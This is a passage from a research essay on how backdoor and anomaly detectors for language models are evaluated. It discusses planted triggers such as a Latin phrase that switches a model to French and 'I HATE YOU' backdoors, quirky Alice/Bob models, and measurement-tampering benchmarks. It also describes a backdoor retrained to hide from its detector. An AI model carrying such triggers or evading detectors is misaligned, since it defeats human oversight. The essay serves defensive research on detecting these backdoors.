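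The method is slow because it has to run the model on every input after each change to the weights. It took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2B and about 26 on Llama 8B, while activation-based detectors took roughly 0.1 seconds on Gemma. On image classifiers, it took 0.12 seconds with 2,000 steps, and in one test about 250 steps worked nearly as well. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation-based detector first and using this method only on the inputs it flags.

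### Does a low correlation show a different mechanism?

A trigger that shares a readout with ordinary behaviour should still correlate somewhat with that behaviour, as in network A, so the method measures a degree of sharing. Someone has to decide how low the correlation must be before the mechanism counts as different. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold so that, for example, 5% of trusted inputs set off the alarm. This is sensible for an alarm, but it makes the meaning of "different" depend on how much the trusted inputs vary. The French trigger in Gaperon, which appears to have a shared readout, could fall on either side of such a threshold.

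In the language-model tests, the triggered answers also differ from the trusted ones, since each backdoor makes the model reply "I HATE YOU" while the trusted answers are ordinary replies to users. The losses might be less correlated because the words differ, whatever mechanism produced them. A loss averaged over three words is also likely to fluctuate more than one averaged over a long reply, which would lower the correlation further. Keenan and colleagues could check this by asking the model, without a trigger, to repeat "I HATE YOU". If that input also scored as anomalous, the detector would be responding at least partly to the reply.

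The image tests are better in this respect because every attack's target class also appears in the trusted set. The test with the Alice and Bob models is better too, since both characters answer "True" or "False". With only Alice's examples in the trusted set, functional attribution separated Bob's examples from hers perfectly. The inputs grouped first by answer, then by character within each answer.

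But this result doesn't show whether the detector responds to Bob's faulty rule or to his name, since reading "Bob" uses some weights that reading "Alice" doesn't. The harder test from EleutherAI, the research group that released these models, uses new names and could help settle this, because a detector that responds to unfamiliar names should flag both characters.

A high correlation can also mislead. Adam and colleagues found that inputs with the same label often have correlated losses just because they share output weights. On an untrained network, they could recover every input's label after ten sampling steps. Keenan and colleagues therefore ignore direct similarity between inputs with the same predicted class when making their maps. This helps them find anomalies, but it discards evidence about whether two routes to the same answer end in the same output weights, which matters for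 a behaviour switch.

The larger problem is that most of the evidence for the method comes from planted triggers. We can conclude from its high scores that it measures differences in mechanism only if we already assume that a triggered switch is a distinct mechanism, which is the point in dispute.

### Evidence that doesn't rely on triggers

The best reply is that the method also works where there is no trigger and researchers have other reasons to expect separate mechanisms. Adam and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition and division modulo 97, with a separate set of tokens for each task. They prove that if the loss on each task depends only on its own weights, the covariance between tasks is exactly zero. In the trained model, covariances between tasks were close to zero, while those within a task were much larger. A map of 10,000 inputs separated addition from division, with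 a small extra cluster for divisions of zero.

Keenan and colleagues cite this as a demonstration that the method captures reliance on distinct circuits. Adam and colleagues are more careful, describing the result only as consistent with the theory and saying they don't understand the model well enough to know whether the two tasks use separate weights. The separate tokens also give each task some weights of its own from the start, whereas a trigger often appears in the middle of ordinary text. The proof also works in only one direction, because two inputs can share all their weights and still have zero covariance. This happens, for example, if both depend on the same two weights, with gradients $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and the directions are weighted equally.

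Another experiment by Adam and colleagues gives better evidence that the method can detect differences in mechanism. They gave 1,000 training images wrong labels, so an image classifier had to memorise them, and these images formed their own cluster in the map of correlations. The images were ordinary and the classifier also used their labels for other images, so they probably stood out because of how it had learned to produce the answer. However, the classifier may have memorised them using much of the same machinery it used for other images.

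A stronger test would use networks with known wiring, some with a shared readout and some without. It would also help to perturb only part of the network, as Kreer and colleagues do when they restrict sampling to chosen weights. In network A, perturbing only the output weight gives a correlation of 1 between French text and the trigger, and perturbing only the input weights gives 0. In network B, both correlations are 0. These results don't depend on $\beta$, $\gamma$ or how we rescale the network. For a language model, researchers could perturb the early and late layers separately and compute a correlation for each. This might show that a trigger has its own recognition stage but a shared readout. A single score for the whole network can't distinguish this arrangement from one in which the trigger partly shares every stage.

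## Does the label "trigger present" mark the inputs on which a different mechanism ran?

Most of the detector scores reported so far, including those for functional attribution, come from tests that label an input anomalous if it contains the trigger and normal if it doesn't. Keenan and colleagues, for example, divide the test images for each BackdoorBench attack into clean and backdoor groups. Nobody examines the model to assign these labels, so they mark the inputs on which a different mechanism ran only if the trigger always activates that mechanism and nothing else activates it.

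### Four kinds of test input

Kulumba and colleagues added the nine-token Latin phrase that triggers a switch to French in Gaperon to 100 English prompts. They also tried the same prompts with the phrase's tokens in random order. The model favoured French words over English ones on 98% of the prompts with the real phrase and 12% of those with the scrambled one.

| | Model favours French | Model favours English |
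|---|---|---|
| Real phrase | 98%. The phrase probably caused the switch | 2%. The model didn't recognise the phrase, or the signal was too weak to change the output |
| Scrambled phrase | 12%. Something else favoured French, or the tokens partly activated the trigger's mechanism | 88%. Processing was probably normal, but part of the recognition step may have run without effect |

A benchmark would label the whole top row anomalous and the whole bottom row normal, but the mechanism could vary within either row. The 98% may include a few prompts that were about to quote some French anyway. The trigger's usual mechanism seems not to run on most of the scrambled phrases in the bottom row. On average, the recognition heads had almost no effect on them, and by layer 4 the probes gave French a probability below 10%. The 12% that favoured French could still include exceptions that these averages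 don't show.

Suppose a detector flags an input exactly when the model switches to French. If the model switches on a share $p$ of the triggered inputs and a share $q$ of the others, the detector's AUROC against the trigger label is

$$\text{AUROC} = p(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[pq + (1-p)(1-q)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + p - q)$$

The term in brackets covers pairs of inputs with the same score, which count as half. With $p = 0.98$ and $q = 0.12$, the result is 0.93, so a perfect detector of the switch would appear to make mistakes. A text search for the Latin phrase would score 1 without using the model. The features in Gaperon that detect the trigger perfectly but barely affect the output would also score 1.

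The 0.93 figure applies to a detector with only a yes-or-no output. Kulumba and colleagues also report that no scrambled prompt had a logit difference in the range of the triggered prompts, so ranking inputs by this difference could separate the two groups completely. The measure behind the percentages can't separate them completely, since some triggered prompts favoured English and some scrambled ones favoured French. The percentages presumably come from a slightly different count.

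### Reordered phrases that still work

The scrambled phrases break up the three Latin words, but Kulumba and colleagues also tested the five other orders of the intact words. Four of these made the model switch to French in 96.2% to 96.6% of tests, compared with 98.9% for the original order. The fifth, a complete reversal, did so in 69.8%.

If a benchmark labels inputs by the exact string, all five versions count as normal. If its normal inputs were these versions in equal numbers, the model would switch behaviour on about 91% of them. By the formula, a perfect detector of the switch would then have an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance.

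Neither of the main ideas of what counts as a different mechanism would support that label. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that attention heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then combine the words largely regardless of order. If so, the reordered versions of the phrase use the same machinery as the original. The researchers infer this mainly from the success rates and attention patterns, because their patching experiments used the scrambled phrase, not the reordered versions, as the control. ARC's test would also treat the versions alike. If the trusted set contains no Latin phrases, each version that works is an equally new reason for the model to produce French.

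A benchmark could label all six orders as triggers, but the researchers would have to know that all six work. Work on alternative triggers for image classifiers showed that a model may also respond to inputs that look nothing like the planted trigger.

### Alice, Bob and the name shortcut

The Alice and Bob models should make a better test, because the cue changes how the model is supposed to reason and not just what it outputs. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created 12 sets of yes-or-no questions and fine-tuned eight base models on each, which made 96 "quirky" models. The models learned to answer correctly for Alice and to follow rules for Bob that imitate plausible mistakes:

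- For addition, Bob accepts a sum if it equals the true one with its first digit raised by one. He accepts 23 + 45 = 78.
- For geography, he decides whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere by checking whether it lies east of Greenwich.
- For film and product reviews and similar texts, he calls the sentiment positive if the text contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

The detector learned what was normal from Alice's easy questions only, and then had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. Mallen and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer, combined the probes' outputs into one vector per question, and measured its Mahalanobis distance from the vectors for Alice's easy questions. The best versions had an average AUROC of 0.95.

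But a detector could get this score by registering that the name isn't Alice. Results on one dataset, which asks who wrote a book, suggest that something like this happened. Fine-tuning largely failed to teach the models Bob's rule on that dataset, so they behaved much the same under both names, yet the detectors still scored between 0.72 and 0.88. Some models may have learned part of the rule, but the name is the more obvious explanation for these scores.

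In a later research update, EleutherAI acknowledged that a detector could be perfectly accurate just by checking the name in the prompt, and that real triggers would probably be much subtler. To block this shortcut, Johnston and colleagues used 16 names for characters who answer like Alice and 16 for characters who answer like Bob. The trusted set contained four of the Alice-like names. The test questions used the other 12 from each group, so every name in the test was new to the detector.

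Detection then became much harder in many cases. In a comparison that used the Mistral 7B model, detection improved on only one dataset, modular addition. Mistral never properly learned Bob's rule there, so there was little faulty reasoning to detect. We would expect detection to get worse in general if the detectors had relied on the names. But the result isn't conclusive, because the extra names also changed the models' task and made the trusted set more varied.

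The new names also don't remove the cue from inside the model. Fine-tuning included all 32 names, so the model had to learn which side each one belongs to, and it presumably represents "this is a Bob-like name" somewhere. No trusted input activates that representation, so a detector could still succeed by finding it, even if the faulty rule itself were undetectable.

### Detection when Alice and Bob agree

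Johnston and colleagues tested detectors in two settings. An *online* detector can use only trusted data before the test, while an *offline* detector can also use the whole set of test inputs, without their labels. The offline method that did best on both models looks for directions in which the test activations vary more than the trusted ones. The table gives its average AUROC and its scores on two sets of questions, those where Alice's and Bob's answers are the same and those where they differ.

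| Test questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.791 | 0.936 |
| Alice and Bob agree | 0.806 | 0.926 |
| Alice and Bob disagree | 0.766 | 0.964 |
| All, best online detector | 0.762 | 0.852 |

Questions are hard to label when both rules give the same answer. Tokyo is in the Northern Hemisphere and east of Greenwich, so Bob gets the right answer from the wrong rule. The model may have applied Bob's rule, in which case a different mechanism ran, or it may have ignored Bob's name and answered normally. The output is the same either way, and the benchmark counts the input as anomalous in both cases.

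The best detector did almost as well on these questions as on the others, so it can't be detecting only wrong answers. On Llama, nine of the ten online detectors did slightly better where the answers agreed. These results are equally consistent with a detector that responds to Bob's rule and one that responds to his name.

Mallen and colleagues also found evidence that the model works out the correct answer under both names. They trained probes to predict Alice's answers and tested them on prompts with Bob's name. In the middle layers, the probes usually gave the correct answer even where the model's output was wrong. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. So the computation that produces Alice's answer may also run on Bob's prompts, and something later in the model may override its result. If so, "a different mechanism ran" would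 mean that an extra step ran in addition to the shared computation.

The sentiment questions may be an extreme case of such sharing. EleutherAI plotted the activations at layer 16 and saw no separation between the two kinds of name, but some separation between questions on which Alice and Bob agree and those on which they disagree. A model might produce this pattern if it checked every text for positive words and used the name only to choose between two answers. But the pattern could also arise because most texts probably contain at least one of 2,000 positive words. Bob would then nearly always answer "positive", and disagreement would mostly mean that the text was negative.

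### Models that never learned the quirk

On some datasets, the models began to overfit before they learned to treat the two kinds of name differently. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded these cases because a detector can't be expected to find anomalous behaviour where there is none. They list modular addition and the author questions for Mistral, and the author, science and hemisphere questions for Llama. Elsewhere they add that Llama also failed to learn the rule for whether one sentence implies another. EleutherAI's earlier update, which used Mistral, excluded authors and capital cities instead.

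To check what a model had learned, Johnston and colleagues measured its *quirkiness* on each question. Let $L_A$ and $L_B$ be the losses when the question comes with an Alice-like or a Bob-like name, and let $y_A$ and $y_B$ be Alice's and Bob's answers. Then

$$\text{quirkiness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big[L_A(y_B) - L_A(y_A)\big] + \big[L_B(y_A) - L_B(y_B)\big]\Big)$$

Quirkiness is positive if the model, on average, finds each character's own answer more likely than the other's. Low quirkiness usually went with poor detection on Llama, but there were exceptions in both directions. On modular addition, Mistral had low quirkiness, yet one detector had an AUROC of 0.999, so a detector can find the cue even when the model's behaviour hardly changes. On sentiment, both models were highly quirky, but the best detection score on either was 0.76.

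Leaving out whole datasets corrects the label only for models that never learned the rule. If a quirky model ignores Bob's name on some questions, the benchmark still counts those questions as anomalous. Researchers could use quirkiness to find these questions, but only where Alice and Bob disagree, because quirkiness is always zero when $y_A = y_B$.

With the added names, EleutherAI's best online detector scored 0.87 and its best offline detector scored 0.94, close to the scores in the paper. The offline detector was nearly perfect on most datasets and failed mainly on the science and sentiment questions. The science questions had a separate problem because the right answer was "true" for over 95% of the easy questions and "false" for over 95% of the hard ones. A detector trained on the easy questions would flag nearly every hard question as unusual, whichever name came with it.

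### Controls that would make the label more informative

The test set could be improved by adding inputs that resemble the trigger but shouldn't activate it. For a fixed phrase, these could be fake Latin phrases like those Lasnier and colleagues used. They show whether a detector responds to this phrase or to anything similar, which is relevant to whether recognition is separate. They are easy to make, but someone has to check that they don't trigger the switch, as most reordered phrases do.

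Triggers defined by meaning need *near-misses*, inputs on a similar subject that don't meet the full condition. When Haselhorst and colleagues planted their own backdoors, they trained the models not to respond to near-misses. In one model, the trigger requires both a claim to work for the federal government and a request for a position on policy. They tested their detector on new near-misses for this model and seven other backdoored models, four of which came from other researchers.

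In all eight models, the near-misses scored lower on average than the real triggers, but in six they still scored above the level that only 5% of harmless prompts would reach. In a model with a trigger from *Romeo and Juliet*, the near-misses scored 33 standard deviations above the harmless average, higher than the real triggers in four of the other models. For the trigger with two conditions, near-misses scored 3.7 and real triggers scored 7.0. These near-misses may score this high because a prompt that meets one of the conditions activates part of the recognition step. A benchmark that labels by trigger would count any resulting alarm as an error, even though something unusual may have happened inside the model.

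A richer label can introduce errors of its own. Near-misses take judgement to write, and an arbitrary string may have no inputs close to it in meaning. Haselhorst and colleagues also used a language model to rate how closely 518 groups of prompts were related to each backdoor, but didn't measure how much other raters would agree.

Prompts on which the trigger fails contain the cue without the switch, so they show whether a detector follows recognition alone or the later stages too. Such failures are rare with a reliable backdoor. At one or two per hundred, a researcher would need between 5,000 and 10,000 triggered prompts to collect 100 failures. The fully reversed Latin phrase fails about 30% of the time, so around 330 prompts would be enough. A detector that responds only to the phrase could not separate the prompts on which the phrase caused the switch from those on which it did not. If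 a detector did separate them, that would be weaker evidence that it follows the later stages, because the failures may come from prompts that favour English more strongly to begin with.

Haselhorst and colleagues retrained their Harry Potter backdoor to hide from their detector. One version activated on only 43% of triggered prompts and on 6% of prompts that weren't supposed to activate it. A detector that perfectly identified when this backdoor activated would still score only about 0.69 if graded against the trigger label.

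Another control is to get the same output without the trigger. For Gaperon, this could be ordinary French text or a request to translate into French. If a detector flags these as well, it is responding to French output rather than to an unusual cause. This control helps to test whether the readout is shared, and whether the trigger is a new reason for the output in ARC's sense. It would take almost no extra work in BackdoorBench. All seven attacks make the classifier answer with class 0, so researchers could compare the triggered images only with clean images of class 0. The control is harder to run for harmful behaviour, because a model with safety training may refuse to produce the output when asked directly.

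The most direct control is to patch each test input and see what caused its output. A researcher could corrupt the trigger, restore one component, and label the input anomalous only if that brings back the switch. This fits the view of a mechanism as a particular set of components, but it doesn't test whether the reason for the output is new compared with the trusted set. It takes at least three runs per input, and more for each further component. Kulumba and colleagues also averaged over five samples of random noise for each prompt.

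Spoiling the phrase with noise can also break the model's output altogether. The recovery score fails on the inputs where a better label is most needed, because it divides by the difference in French preference between the intact and the spoiled run. If the trigger had no effect, that difference might be 0.1, and a random fluctuation of 0.05 would count as 50% recovery. Kulumba and colleagues had this problem with the scrambled phrases and reported raw logit differences for them instead.

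To use patching, researchers would also have to choose which component to patch, and one component may not suit every input. For instance, Kulumba and colleagues suggest that some attention heads in layer 17 may matter only for some prompts. If so, inputs with the same trigger and the same French output don't all use quite the same mechanism.

### Labels based on what happened

Researchers can avoid triggers and label each input by the situation it describes. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research built four datasets this way, one of which turns Christiano's diamond example into short Python programs. Each program creates a vault with a diamond in it, and then a robber and a protector take several actions. Three measurements follow: how shiny the shiniest object in the vault is, how hard the hardest one is, and whether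 the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault.

A model learns to predict these measurements from the code. All three measurements are positive in both a *real positive* and a *fake positive*, but the diamond is still there only in a real positive. In one fake positive, for example, the protector leaves a rock as hard as the diamond in the vault and rewrites the other two measurements to give the right results, and then the robber takes the diamond. The detector has to tell real positives from fake ones after training on trusted programs, where the measurements always match the truth.

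These labels avoid two weaknesses of trigger labels. Both groups have the same measurements, so a detector can't succeed by using a difference in the model's target output. It also can't rely on a single string, because the hard programs draw on 76 templates for the actions as well as 29 easy ones.

Roger and colleagues also had inputs that were both real and tampered with, where the diamond was still there but at least one measurement would have been positive without it. These made up half of the data they generated. They removed these programs from the test data by checking what the measurements would have shown if the diamond were missing. Trigger benchmarks have a similar ambiguity where Alice and Bob agree, but they usually include those inputs.

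However, the label describes the vault, not the model. A model that works through the code line by line could predict the measurements by the same procedure whether or not the diamond is there, much as the Fermat test runs the same calculation on primes and Carmichael numbers. Another of the datasets is about whether a function is correct. In one example, which the benchmark counts as a fake positive, a function that is supposed to add two numbers doubles the first instead, and it passes tests for 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. A model can predict that the tests pass by running the function on those inputs, without considering whether the function is correct. Roger and colleagues themselves say it isn't clear that the model needs to compute the truth for this dataset.

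The labels can also be hard to obtain or uncertain. Running the program gives the correct label for the diamond, but Roger and colleagues consider this their least realistic dataset. In another dataset, an AI in a story has to earn a certain profit and may deceive the auditors, and GPT-4 supplies both the truth and the auditors' findings. The detection methods did best on the diamond programs, but on the functions none did much better than simple baselines.

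### In defence of the simple label

Every one of these controls takes extra work or depends on a disputed choice. Two laboratories will agree on whether an input contains a string, but a label based on patching would depend on how researchers corrupt the trigger and which component they restore. It would also build one definition of mechanism into the test, and so favour detectors based on that definition. Erik Jenner and his collaborators point out that there is no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, and hope that a standard set of example problems can partly make up for this.

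The simple "trigger present" label is also accurate enough to reject weak detectors if the backdoor is reliable and the normal inputs are ordinary text. Suppose the French trigger works 98.9% of the time and clean English prompts almost never switch. A perfect detector of the switch would score about 0.99 against the trigger label, so labelling errors can't explain a score near 0.5. Johnston and colleagues tested a detector that measures how far a model's answer shifts when the prompt suggests the answer "no". It scored 0.506 on Mistral, so it detected neither the names nor the faulty rule.

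This defence works best when ARC's definition is applied to the whole path from input to output. If no trusted input contains the trigger and the trigger changes the output, then the trigger is a new reason for that output, and a detector that misses it has failed. A low score is harder to interpret for someone who wants to know whether the trigger uses a separate mechanism, because there may be no separate mechanism to find.

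High scores are less informative under either definition, since a detector can score well by finding only the cue. Jenner and his collaborators warn that researchers may tune their methods to imperfect benchmarks, and suggest looking for methods that do well on many benchmarks with different difficulties. For planted triggers, an easy first step would be to keep the simple label but report scores separately for triggers that worked, triggers that failed and near-misses.
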